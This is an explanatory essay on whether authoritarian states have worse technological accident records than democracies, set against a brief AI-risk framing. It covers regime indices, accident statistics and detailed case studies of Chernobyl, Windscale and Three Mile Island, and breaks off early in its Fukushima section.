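# Whether authoritarian states have worse technological accident records than democracies

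## What the question means and what would answer it

Many people believe that authoritarian states handle dangerous technology less safely than democracies do. The usual evidence comes from nuclear reactors, submarines, chemical stores, coal mines, railways and laboratories. Recently, people have also used this belief in arguments about artificial intelligence. If it is true, a powerful AI system would be more likely to cause a disaster if an authoritarian state controlled it. It would matter little whether the state had built the system or stolen it by copying its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model.

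Foreign Affairs' *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023) opens its case about Chinese AI with the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident, which it attributes to a flawed design, operators' mistakes and "authoritarian crisis bungling". A flawed design and operators' mistakes make an accident more likely, while a bungled response makes it worse.

So there are really three claims here:

- Authoritarian states have more accidents for the same amount of activity.
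- Their accidents do more harm.
- They hide accidents and learn less from them.

Any one of these claims could be true without the others. A government that can evacuate a city by decree might have many accidents but few deaths in each. Another might run its reactors as safely as any other country and still lie about a leak. Concealment also makes the other two claims harder to test, because a state that hides its accidents will look safe in any table that relies on its own figures.

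Each question also needs different evidence. Comparing how often accidents happen requires counts that outsiders can check, relative to the amount of activity. Comparing harm requires looking at accidents of similar physical size and at how fast warnings and rescuers reached people. Comparing official death tolls with independent ones helps show whether a state hides accidents, and checking whether the same failure happened again helps show whether it learns from them.

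### Which states count as authoritarian

In an authoritarian state, people cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections, and the rulers restrict the press, the courts and the opposition. In a democracy, voters can remove the government, while courts, a free press and independent associations constrain it. Many countries fit neither description well. They may hold elections that the opposition can contest but hardly ever win, or have lively newspapers but weak courts. Political scientists therefore score countries on a scale and set cutoffs between categories.

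The largest such effort is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a University of Gothenburg project that draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses V-Dem data to sort countries into four types.

| Type | What puts a country there | Examples in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | China, North Korea, Saudi Arabia |
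| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but too little freedom or fairness | Russia, India, Singapore |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory freedom of expression and association | United States, United Kingdom, Brazil |
| Liberal democracy | All of that, plus courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, and equality before the law | Japan, Taiwan, Germany |

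The most important distinction is between the two autocratic types and the two democratic ones. *Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018) classifies a country as democratic if it passes three tests. It must score above 2, on a scale from 0 to 4, for having real multiparty elections, and above 2 on the same scale for how free and fair those elections are. It must also score above 0.5 on an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1 and combines 41 indicators.

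Hybrid regimes cluster around that line. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, but 21 of those countries are so close to the line that measurement error could have put them on the wrong side. Mexico and Indonesia are just below it, and Kenya and Malaysia are just above. The true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

An older scale, Polity, puts hybrids in a separate category. The Center for Systemic Peace's *The Polity Project* describes a score from -10, a hereditary monarchy, to +10, a consolidated democracy. Countries from -10 to -6 are autocracies, those from +6 to +10 are democracies, and most of the rest are "anocracies", which mix the two. Polity rates how leaders come to office, what constrains them and how open political competition is. It has no separate score for press freedom, a drawback here because the usual explanation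 of why democracies should be safer depends heavily on journalists and whistle-blowers. The data also stop in 2018.

The choice of index affects how some countries are classified. Lührmann and colleagues found that their classification disagreed with other well-known datasets on 7% to 12% of country-years (one country in one year). They also cite a count of at least 18 ways researchers have turned Polity scores into a list of democracies. These differences don't change the classification of China or the Soviet Union, but they could change India's, and a statistical result that depends on how India is classified is probably not worth much.

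Regimes change, so each accident is classified by the country's regime in the year it happened. The table lists the United States as an electoral democracy, but V-Dem classed it as a liberal democracy for more than half a century until 2025. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania therefore counts as an accident in a liberal democracy.

### State capacity

Singapore is an electoral autocracy under this scheme, but rich and efficiently run. Anyone who expects a chemical plant there to be badly maintained is probably thinking of something else that many autocracies share, such as poverty or inefficient government.

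One candidate is low state capacity. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, for example by inspecting factories and enforcing rules. In *Leviathan’s Latent Dimensions*, Hanson and Sigman divide it into the ability to raise taxes, use force, and administer. Accidents depend mostly on administrative ability, which takes competent officials, decent records, and reach into distant provinces. A state can be strong in one of the three abilities and weaker in another, although Hanson and Sigman find that they tend to go together.

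State capacity should be kept separate from regime type. Capacity is how well a state carries out a policy, while regime type concerns how much say the public had in choosing it. A state that cannot act should also be distinguished from one that has decided not to. If no inspector ever visits a warehouse full of explosives, the ministry may have no inspectors to send, or it may have hundreds of them and orders to leave the owner alone. The warehouse is equally dangerous in both cases, but the remedy is different, and poor democracies lack inspectors too.

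Poverty creates a similar problem. Poor countries tend to have older equipment and to be less democratic, so poverty could cause a safety gap that appears to be caused by authoritarian rule. Statisticians call such a factor a confounder.

### Accident rates and exposure

Big countries have more accidents than small ones because they do more of everything. The accident rate corrects for this by dividing accidents or deaths by exposure, which is the amount of the risky activity, such as tonnes of coal mined, passenger-kilometres travelled or years of reactor operation.

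Suppose that in one year country A mines 2,000 million tonnes of coal and 400 of its miners die, while country B mines 50 million tonnes and 50 of its miners die. A has eight times as many deaths, but its rate is 0.2 deaths per million tonnes (400 ÷ 2,000), a fifth of B's rate of 1.0 (50 ÷ 50).

The choice of exposure measure can reverse the answer. Suppose A employs a million miners and B, whose mines have fewer machines, employs 200,000. A now has 0.4 deaths per thousand miners and B has 0.25, so a miner is safer in B. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and someone who wants to make a country look good can usually find a denominator that helps.

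Accident rates are also a poor guide to risk when accidents are very rare. A state that runs 20 reactors for 40 years accumulates 800 reactor-years. If its true risk is one severe accident per 2,000 reactor-years, it should expect 0.4 accidents over that period. Assuming accidents are independent, its chance of having none is e^(-0.4), or about 67%. A state with the same number of reactor-years and a quarter of the risk would have about a 90% chance. Usually neither state would have an accident, so their records would not show which was safer. Coal mining allows a much better test than nuclear power because deaths occur regularly.

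### How a disaster gets into the statistics

The best-known worldwide count of disasters is the Emergency Events Database (EM-DAT), which the Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters (CRED) at the University of Louvain in Belgium has run since 1988. It covers natural and technological disasters, and EM-DAT's *General Definitions and Concepts* limits the technological ones to unintentional accidents. *Characteristics of Technological Disasters* (Altintas, Ataman and Ongar, 2024) describes EM-DAT's three classes of technological disaster: industrial accidents such as chemical spills and radiation releases, transport accidents, and a miscellaneous class that includes dam collapses.

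To get in, an event has to meet at least one of the conditions in EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria*:

- at least ten people dead or missing;
- at least 100 people affected, injured or homeless;
- an emergency declaration or a call for international assistance.

CRED's *Technological Disasters* (2022) records 5,390 technological disasters from 2000 to 2021, with 166,068 reported deaths. These disasters made up 41% of all entries, and 69% of them were transport accidents.

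Comparing regime types by simply sorting those 5,390 events would be a mistake because the database has no measure of exposure. It also assigns each transport accident to the country where it happened, so wrecks of migrant boats in the Mediterranean are counted under Italy and Libya, even though they have little to do with how either country regulates shipping.

The threshold also excludes most of the harm. CRED's road deaths by continent add up to about 43,600 over the 22 years, while the World Health Organization estimated 1.35 million for 2016 alone. The gap arises because nearly all road crashes kill fewer than ten people. Mining accidents that kill two or three workers would mostly be excluded too. PreventionWeb's *EM-DAT and quantitative analysis* calls the numbers 10 and 100 arbitrary, and notes that small, frequent disasters can do more damage in total than large ones. It also describes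 a "period of emergency" as typically a political definition, which is a weakness for comparing regimes because a government that doesn't want to draw attention to an accident can choose not to declare an emergency.

Accident records also depend on who reports the events. Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues explain in *EM-DAT* that the database's staff compile entries from documents that others publish. Between 2000 and 2023, the news agency Agence France-Presse supplied figures for 9,366 entries, including natural disasters, while national governments' reports supplied figures for 402. Countries with good monitoring systems or heavy foreign press coverage are therefore likely to be better represented. A country that keeps reporters out may look safer than it is, and official figures can correct this only to the extent that they are honest.

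### Near misses, safety culture and normal accidents

Serious accidents often follow smaller failures. A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but did not, such as a valve that stuck on a day when the backup worked. It serves as a warning if somebody reports it and somebody else acts on the report. An organisation's safety culture is its habits of noticing, reporting and correcting dangers. Most explanations of why authoritarian states should be more dangerous are based on the claim that people who fear punishment do not report problems.

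In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow made the influential argument that some technologies will produce serious accidents however well they are managed. He developed the idea after the Three Mile Island accident, and it rests on two properties of a system. One is complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in ways that neither designers nor operators foresaw. The other is tight coupling, meaning that each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody has time to work out what is going wrong. In a system with both, several trivial failures can combine into a disaster even though each had its own backup. Perrow called such accidents normal because they are built into the system, though they may still be rare.

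On this view, more safeguards do not necessarily help, because every alarm and backup adds complexity. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) contrasts Perrow with the more optimistic school of "high-reliability organisations", whose supporters point out that some organisations fail less often than one would expect given their technology. They conclude that people can manage hazardous systems more or less safely.

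If Perrow is right about reactors, a change of regime would not remove the risk of a meltdown, though it might affect how many people a meltdown harmed and whether the public heard about it. If the high-reliability school is right, management greatly affects the risk, so it matters whether authoritarian rule makes management worse.

Even Perrow did not think that every disaster was a normal accident. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, he described recent history as full of failed regulation, ignored warnings and inept responses, but added that some systems are "just too dangerous to exist". Politics could greatly affect how well a country regulates technology, heeds warnings and responds to accidents.

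### The trouble with famous disasters

Most people who argue about this subject rely on a few famous cases, and fame is a poor way of choosing them. Berfrois' *Windscale, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and now Fukushima*, an anthropologist's essay, lists four grave reactor accidents and calls Windscale, in Britain in 1957, "the one that is never mentioned". Three of the four happened in democracies. Someone who remembers only Chernobyl will conclude that authoritarian states have worse records, though the full list may suggest the opposite. Neither conclusion adjusts for exposure, and most of the world's reactors have been in democracies.

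Secrecy distorts the sample further. Successful cover-ups keep accidents from becoming famous, so the worst concealment may be missing altogether, while failed ones make accidents more notorious. The well-known authoritarian disasters are therefore likely to include an unusual number of failed cover-ups. In a democracy, reporters can make an accident famous even if it killed nobody. Even a complete list of disasters would leave out the dangerous plants that ran for decades without trouble.

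Pairing each case with comparable accidents elsewhere corrects some of this. Suppose managers in an authoritarian state ignored written warnings before an explosion. If managers in a democracy ignored the same sort of warning before the same sort of explosion, there is less reason to blame dictatorship. If the democracy then published a full inquiry and changed its rules, while the authoritarian state jailed a few officials and sealed the file, the pair supports the claim about hiding and learning but not the claim about frequency. Pairs cannot supply an accident rate, and whoever chooses them can bias the result. A long record of coal-mining deaths and tonnages is better evidence on frequency than any number of well-matched reactor accidents, as long as the deaths were honestly counted.

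## Chernobyl, 1986

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl power station, north of Kiev in Soviet Ukraine, exploded and burned. The accident is evidence about authoritarian rule only if some of its causes depended on the Soviet system.

Most of the technical detail comes from two reports by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency. The first is the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. The group revised its account in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, and attached a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under the engineer N. A. Shteynberg.

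### The reactor

A reactor runs on a chain reaction. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms. Slow neutrons do this far more readily than fast ones, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons. Operators slow the reaction by pushing in rods that absorb neutrons, and speed it up by pulling them out.

In most Western reactors, ordinary water is both the coolant and the moderator, which slows the neutrons. If the water boils away, the neutrons stay fast and the reaction dies down. Chernobyl used the RBMK, a different type that the Soviet Union built only on its own territory, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*. In an RBMK, graphite blocks slow the neutrons, and water carries off the heat, boiling as it rises through almost 1,700 vertical tubes that hold the fuel.

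In such a reactor, the graphite keeps the reaction going even when water is lost. The reaction can even speed up, because steam is much less dense than water and absorbs far fewer neutrons. A faster reaction produces more heat, which makes more steam and speeds the reaction up further. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids and this property a positive void coefficient.

The World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986* explains that a new RBMK core has a negative void coefficient, meaning that steam in the coolant reduces reactivity. The coefficient rose as the fuel aged and as operators withdrew rods. At high power, the heating of the fuel damped the reaction and offset the boost from steam. Below about 20% of full power, according to INSAG-1, the steam effect was stronger, so any rise in power tended to cause a further rise.

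Reactors are controllable only because a small share of their neutrons, less than 1%, appear some seconds after an atom splits. While the chain reaction needs these late neutrons to keep going, power changes slowly enough for people and machines to respond. If the reaction speeds up by more than that share, it no longer needs them, and power can multiply in a fraction of a second. According to figures in INSAG-7, losing all the water in an RBMK with well-used fuel would speed up the reaction by four to five times that share, although the designers had calculated that the loss would shut the reactor down.

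The emergency shutdown system had a separate flaw. Most of the 211 control rods had a length of graphite, called a displacer, hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons. When an operator pulled a rod up, the displacer kept water out of the space it left, so that moving the rod affected the reaction more. With the rod fully out, the displacer sat in the middle of the 7-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water at each end. When the rod started back down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so for the first few seconds an emergency shutdown could increase the reaction in the lower part of the core. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

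This mattered little if many rods were already partway in, because their absorbing sections began to work at once. Safety therefore depended on the operating reactivity margin, the equivalent number of rods still in the core. The rules required the chief engineer's permission to run with fewer than 26, and an immediate shutdown at 15. Shteynberg's commission cited calculations in which the emergency system cut the reaction strongly with a margin of about 30 rods, but accelerated it for the first eight seconds with a margin of seven.

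The operators did not know this. Their manual treated the margin as a means of keeping power even across a very wide core, and no gauge in the control room displayed it. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it.

### The night of 25 to 26 April

The accident happened during a safety test. If the station lost its outside electricity supply, the cooling pumps would need power until the diesel generators started. The designers thought that a turbine still spinning after its steam had been cut off could supply that power for 40 to 50 seconds. Unit 4 had gone into service in December 1983 without a test of this idea, and earlier trials at the plant had failed because the voltage fell too fast. The staff saw the new trial as an electrical test and gave little thought to the reactor. They planned to run it at 700 to 1,000 megawatts (MW) of heat, compared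 with 3,200 MW at full power.

The operators began to lower the reactor's power at 01:06 on 25 April and reached 1,600 MW by 03:47. A reactor whose power has just fallen builds up xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, so operators have to withdraw control rods to keep it running. By 07:10 the margin had dropped to 13.2 rods, below the level at which they were required to shut the reactor down. They kept it running, though according to the log the computer was leaving 12 rods out of its calculation.

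At 14:00 the operators disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the test plan required. Then the controller of the Kiev electricity grid asked them to postpone the test, and the reactor ran at half power for nine more hours with its emergency cooling off.

The reduction resumed at 23:10. At 00:28, with the reactor at about 500 MW, an operator switched from one automatic control system to another and the power collapsed to 30 MW. INSAG-1 attributed this to an operator's mistake, but Shteynberg's commission could not establish the cause. The staff pulled out more rods to raise the power and had steadied the reactor at about 200 MW by 01:03. This was well below the planned level, but they decided to go ahead with the test. At such low power they had no useful readings from inside the core, and controlling the reactor could take as many as 1,000 adjustments an hour.

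By 01:07 the operators had started two extra pumps, so that all eight were running. Water was entering the core only about 3°C below boiling point, so a small rise in power could produce a lot of steam. At 01:22:30 the computer recorded the positions of the rods on tape. Specialists later analysed the tape at another plant and found that the margin had been eight rods.

The test began at 01:23:04, when the staff cut the steam to the turbine. Four of the pumps slowed down as the turbine did. Water flow fell by 10% to 15% over the next 35 seconds, but Shteynberg's commission found no rise in power that required action.

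At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, AZ-5. Nobody has established why. It may simply have been the end of the test.

The control rods started down, and within three seconds the power had passed 530 MW and was climbing fast. Fuel near the bottom of the core overheated and burst its tubes. The chamber around the core could withstand the steam from two broken tubes, but more than two had burst. The pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne cover, which tore apart the remaining tubes and jammed the rods partway down. Soviet modellers calculated in 1986 that the power had reached 100 times its normal maximum within four seconds. A second explosion followed two or three seconds after the first. Air then reached the hot graphite, which caught fire. Large releases of radioactive material continued until after 5 May.

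Experts still disagreed years later about what set off the surge. Shteynberg's commission concluded that pressing the button did. The institute that had designed the reactor calculated that the rods alone could not have done enough damage, and suspected a further disturbance, such as failing pumps. INSAG-7 concluded that the rods were probably decisive, but that it hardly mattered which flaw came last, since several could have destroyed the reactor.

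### What the designers already knew

On 30 November 1975, an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, damaged the core and released radioactive material. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in one fuel tube. A commission set up by the ministry in charge of the design seems not to have believed this, because in 1976 it recommended work on the steam effect and on whether the shutdown system was adequate. The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific supervisor, wanted a faster shutdown system. None of this had been done by 1986. Staff at Chernobyl never learned the nature or causes of the Leningrad accident, although the operators there, like those at Chernobyl, had been running the reactor with far too few control rods in the core.

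Start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's Unit 4 revealed the rod flaw in late 1983. That December, the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown could speed up the reaction and that closer study would probably reveal other dangerous situations.

In February 1984 the chief designer's organisation followed up the warning by writing to every plant with an RBMK that it intended to limit the number of rods operators could withdraw completely. The limit never entered the operating rules, and nobody explained its purpose to operators. According to INSAG-7, many specialists believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. The proposed limit was also too weak. Shteynberg's commission found that it would have allowed a margin of only three to five rods.

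Within six weeks of the explosion, Soviet officials had announced more fixed absorbers in the core, a higher minimum reactivity margin and a limit on how far control rods could be withdrawn. Engineers later replaced the rods and added a system that could shut a reactor down in 2.5 seconds. The Soviet state learned from Chernobyl, but it had enough information to make many of these changes before the accident.

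### Who was to blame

Soviet scientists presented their account of the accident to the IAEA in Vienna in August 1986. Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986) called it "very frank" and noted that it put heavy blame on the staff. The IAEA's advisers found the account plausible and wrote in INSAG-1 of a "series of wilful violations of procedure", but they withdrew much of this assessment six years later.

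| What the operators did | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the reactor at 200 MW | Broke a ban on running below 700 MW | No such ban existed |
| Disconnected emergency cooling | Broke the rules | Had permission; no effect on the explosion |
| Ran all eight pumps | Broke the rules | No ban, though flow in some pumps was too high |
| Blocked the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | Removed a step that would have saved the reactor | Followed procedure; the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
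| Left too few rods in the core | Broke the rules | Broke the rules, with worse effects than the experts had realised |

INSAG-1 also says a computer printout showed the operators, just before the test, that too few control rods remained in the core. Shteynberg's commission found that the operators never had that result, because specialists calculated it only after the accident.

The advisers still thought it indefensible that the operators had changed the test on the spot when the reactor was not in the planned condition. But they now gave more weight to the design, to the lack of a strong and independent regulator, and to a poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. A. S. Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, thought that even this version was wrong, and in Nuclear Engineering International he disputed its account of the cooling water.

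The Soviet leadership had heard a fuller explanation before the Vienna meeting. V. P. Volkov, head of a reactor safety group at the Kurchatov Institute, blamed the rods and the steam effect in a letter to the institute's director on 1 May, and wrote to the country's leaders on 9 May. On 3 July the head of the government's investigation told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that both the reactor's design and the staff's conduct were dangerous. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) contains the record of that session in English.

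The Soviet delegation's report in Vienna admitted faults in the reactor's design, as the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* shows, but it left out the behaviour of the control rods. Western analysts, who could not reproduce the power surge in their own models, were apparently the first to suggest publicly that the rods had caused it. Soviet experts confirmed this in 1987.

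According to an article in Nuclear Engineering International, Western nuclear industry representatives endorsed the main points of the Soviet account, which blamed reckless operators, because they were anxious to reassure the public at home. Soviet secrecy made the first international verdict unreliable, but foreign experts could have been more sceptical.

### What the public heard

The first reports to Moscow were badly wrong. The energy ministry told the Politburo that the fire was out and the core was cooling, and passed on health officials' opinion that nobody needed to leave Pripyat, the town beside the plant. The National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) includes these papers and a secret letter from Vladimir Gubarev, a journalist who visited the site. Gubarev wrote that the radiation levels in the town had been clear within an hour, but that there was no evacuation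 plan and local officials could do nothing without orders from Moscow. Buses took the residents away on the afternoon of 27 April, about a day and a half after the explosion.

Other countries learned of the accident from Sweden. According to Kyiv Post's *The discovery*, a radiation monitor at the Forsmark nuclear plant sounded an alarm just before 7 a.m. on Monday 28 April, as the first employees arrived, and the managers, suspecting their own reactors, sent about 800 people away from the site. Sweden's radiation protection institute (SSI) heard of raised readings at about 10 a.m., and its task force was meeting half an hour later, according to its report *Chernobyl* (1986). Analysis of the winds soon indicated that the source was to the east.

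Time reported that Soviet officials insisted for six hours that nothing had happened. At 9 p.m. in Moscow, almost 68 hours after the explosion, a television newsreader read a four-sentence statement that an accident had damaged a reactor and that those affected were receiving help. It contained nothing about radiation or how people should protect themselves. UPI (1986) described it as the first time the Soviet Union had acknowledged a nuclear accident. The Politburo had ordered an announcement that day, so the Swedish alarm may not have been the only reason for the statement. But the earlier denials suggest that the silence could have lasted longer.

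On the morning of April 29, the Politburo heard that the situation was "catastrophic", according to the diary of Vorotnikov, one of its members (*April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes*). Officials then approved one text for the press, another for capitalist governments and a third for socialist ones.

Soviet authorities kept radiation doses secret for much longer. Ukrainian records published by the Wilson Center show that 468 people were in hospital by 30 April, including 79 children. Secret Politburo papers put the number at 10,198 on 12 May, of whom 345 had symptoms of radiation sickness. For INSAG-1, the Soviet delegation reported in August that about 300 people had been in hospital, all of them plant staff or rescue workers. These figures do not necessarily contradict each other, because doctors may have admitted most of the others only for observation, but the foreign experts had no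 chance to ask about the difference.

On 8 May the health ministry had also raised the permitted radiation dose for the public tenfold, and up to fiftyfold in special cases. Alla Yaroshinskaya, the journalist and member of parliament who copied these papers in 1991, believes this explains why hospitals soon discharged so many patients, though the papers do not prove it. Governments often relax dose limits in an emergency, but the people subject to these limits could not find out about them or object. Other secret instructions required meat plants to mix contaminated meat with ten times as much clean meat and to spread the products around the country. On 8 July the KGB, the Soviet security service, listed the facts about Chernobyl that were to stay classified. The list is now in the Wilson Center's archive.

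Once Moscow understood the scale of the disaster, it could mobilise people in large numbers. It evacuated 135,000 people from within about 30 km of the plant, and around 600,000 workers, known as liquidators, had taken part in the clean-up by 1990. A democracy might have struggled to find so many people so quickly. Many liquidators were conscripts, however. In October 1986 a group of them wrote to the newspaper Pravda to complain that they were ill and lacked proper medical care and winter clothes.

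### How many people died

Estimates of the death toll range from a few dozen to 900,000, mainly because researchers have counted different things.

The lowest figures include only deaths that doctors can trace to the accident. INSAG-1 gives 31 deaths among plant staff and emergency workers, 29 of them from radiation sickness and burns. Nearly two decades later, a United Nations study cited in Savranskaya's collection still put deaths directly due to radiation at fewer than 50.

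Most of the projected deaths are from cancer, and doctors cannot distinguish a cancer caused by Chernobyl from any other. Researchers therefore estimate a population's total dose and multiply it by a risk per unit of dose, which they take largely from studies of people with higher exposures. They usually assume that risk stays proportional to dose even at very low doses. In 1986 the IAEA's advisers expected cancers among the 135,000 evacuees to rise by no more than about 0.6%. If a fifth of the evacuees, or 27,000 people, would have developed cancer anyway, that means at most about 160 extra cases, which would be very hard to detect in health statistics.

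The United Nations study used this method to project about 4,000 deaths among cleanup workers and evacuees. Laka (2011), a Dutch anti-nuclear documentation centre, points out that the underlying reports imply more than 9,000 deaths in Belarus, Ukraine and Russia, a figure that includes millions of people with lower doses. Counting the rest of Europe would raise the total further.

The largest estimates rely on excess mortality, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. Greenpeace attributed 200,000 deaths between 1990 and 2004 to the accident, and a 2009 publication that drew on Russian- and Ukrainian-language studies gave a figure of 900,000. Comparing death rates in more and less contaminated districts can reveal harm that a dose model would miss. But the Soviet Union collapsed during this period, and deaths from heart disease, alcohol and violence rose steeply for reasons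 unrelated to the accident. The highest totals probably include many of those deaths. The projections of several thousand are more credible, though they depend on doses that Soviet officials measured late and partly concealed.

Any comparison with accidents in democracies has to count deaths the same way on both sides. The difference between an estimate of 900,000 deaths from Chernobyl and the confirmed radiation deaths from Fukushima, for example, would mostly reflect the counting methods.

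### Which causes were Soviet

The causes that depended most clearly on the political system involved information and independent checks. A false official explanation of the Leningrad accident stood for years, and no newspaper, court or opposition party could challenge it. The reactor plainly broke Soviet safety rules, including one that required designers to list every departure from the rules. The designers listed none, and the authorities approved the plant anyway. Until 1984 the nuclear safety inspectorate belonged to the ministry responsible for the design. The delay in warning the public and the paralysis of local officials also depended on the political system, although they affected the harm and not the explosion itself.

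Other causes were economic. The designers accepted a large steam effect to get more energy from each load of fuel, and they let operators remove the fixed absorbers that had limited it. They also avoided a fast, complete shutdown in most emergencies because RBMK plants supplied a large part of some regional grids. The ministries had considered two other reactor types for Chernobyl but chose the RBMK because its equipment was easier to obtain, even though their own specifications ranked it worst on engineering and cost. The RBMK also lacked the steel-and-concrete containment building common in the West. IAEA analysts cited by the Los Angeles Times believed that such a building would have greatly reduced the release but been hugely expensive.

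Private companies also cut costs, so these choices were not unique to dictatorships. The political system probably mattered more afterwards, because nobody outside the ministries could force them to reconsider.

The remaining causes could arise almost anywhere. Staff treated a reactor test as an electrical job, improvised after a long delay, and worked from contradictory manuals with poor instruments. Engineers knew of a flaw but assumed that the conditions that would trigger it would never occur. Runaway power surges had also damaged or destroyed experimental reactors in Canada and the United States, as INSAG-1 records, though with far less contamination. Shteynberg's commission quoted an operator from Three Mile Island who argued that operators should never have to face a situation that engineers had not already analysed.

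## Nuclear accidents in democracies, in secret weapons plants and in China

Soviet officials failed to act on warnings about the Chernobyl reactor and then hid the radiation doses. Comparing their conduct with that of officials in Britain, the United States and Japan when reactors failed there can help show whether it was peculiar to the Soviet system.

### Windscale, 1957

Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, made plutonium for British nuclear weapons in two air-cooled reactors with graphite cores. Graphite stores energy as neutrons strike it, so the operators periodically heated the cores to release that energy, a procedure called a Wigner release. In October 1957, the core of the No. 1 reactor caught fire during one of these releases.

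The fire sent about 1,800 terabecquerels (TBq, a measure of radioactivity) of iodine-131 up the chimney, according to McNally, Wakeford and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I*. Iodine-131 collects in the thyroid, and children who drink contaminated milk are most at risk. Officials banned milk from the worst-affected strip of coast for about six weeks and had about three million litres poured down drains. They aimed to keep every child's thyroid dose below 200 milligray. The highest measured dose was 160 milligray, but some untested children may have received as much as 360.

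McNally and colleagues traced 56,086 people born between 1950 and 1958 in Cumbria, the county around the plant. Among the 4,709 born in the more contaminated areas, they found five thyroid cancers from 1981 to 2020. The rate was about a third lower than in the rest of the county, but with so few cases, the true rate could have been anywhere from a quarter to one and a half times the rate elsewhere in the county. The study could easily have missed a small effect, since an earlier projection implied only about eight extra cases in the affected areas. *The unacceptable toll of Britain's nuclear disaster*, in The Irish Times, gives a projection of up to 240 extra deaths from all cancers across the country, which nobody could confirm from health statistics.

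A committee under the physicist Sir William Penney reported on the causes on 26 October, 16 days after the fire. On 8 November the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told MPs that he wanted them to have the fullest possible information, but he gave them what he called a "less technical version" (Hansard, 1957). He had ordered the rewrite after warnings that the report would damage public confidence in the nuclear industry, according to the radio report *Windscale accident papers released* (Learning on Screen, 1988). When an MP asked for the full report in May 1986, twelve days after Chernobyl exploded, a minister replied by citing the published White Papers (Hansard, 1986). The original stayed secret until January 1988, according to the introduction to a reprint of the *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*.

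In Hansard (1988), a minister said the newly released papers revealed nothing new to the public about the fire's causes or effects. If so, the concealment did less damage than its duration suggests. The public knew about the fire, the milk ban and the official explanation within a month. In Hansard (1957), an MP asked on 29 October whether Penney was too close to the work at Windscale to judge it. Macmillan conceded that all the real experts worked in some way for the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the plant.

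He appointed three more committees, and the one on technical questions published its report in July 1958. Its advice included installing better instruments before anyone attempted another Wigner release (Hansard, 1958). *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) credits the accident with establishing the principle that reactors need several barriers against a release of radioactivity.

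### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island failed, and the reactor shut itself down. A valve opened to relieve the pressure and then stuck open, although the instruments indicated that it had closed. The operators had no gauge for the water level around the core. Believing there was plenty of water, they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. This account comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. As at Chernobyl, the control room instruments did not give the operators the information they most needed.

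Unlike the Chernobyl reactor, the one at Three Mile Island had a containment building. The two million people nearby received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was judging an accident for which it was partly responsible, but other federal agencies, the state of Pennsylvania and two universities also studied the effects. The universities concluded that physical harm was negligible. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, thought the main health effect was mental distress.

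The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, found that officials had limited information to give the public early in the accident because the instruments for measuring the radioactive release were deficient. More seriously, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had known about many of the deficiencies for some time before the accident but thought most of them unimportant, according to GAO's *Three Mile Island*, a review by Congress's auditors. Kemeny's commission found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing that it had not put safety first. If a problem affected several plants, the NRC could label it "generic" and license each plant without solving it, much as Soviet officials had approved a reactor with known faults.

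The accident led to extensive changes. At least two NRC inspectors now work full-time at each American plant, operators must report significant events immediately, and companies share what they learn from failures. Soviet officials had not passed on the lessons of the Leningrad accident, so the two systems did differ in how they shared information, though the Americans adopted much of this sharing only after a meltdown.

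### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The tsunami that followed flooded the plant's backup generators, and three reactor cores melted. Wheatley and colleagues measure radiation released on a logarithmic scale. Fukushima scores 7.5 and Chernobyl 8.0, which means Fukushima released about a third as much. These scores should be treated with some caution, because the scale gives Three Mile Island 7.9, which is hard to reconcile with the tiny doses there.

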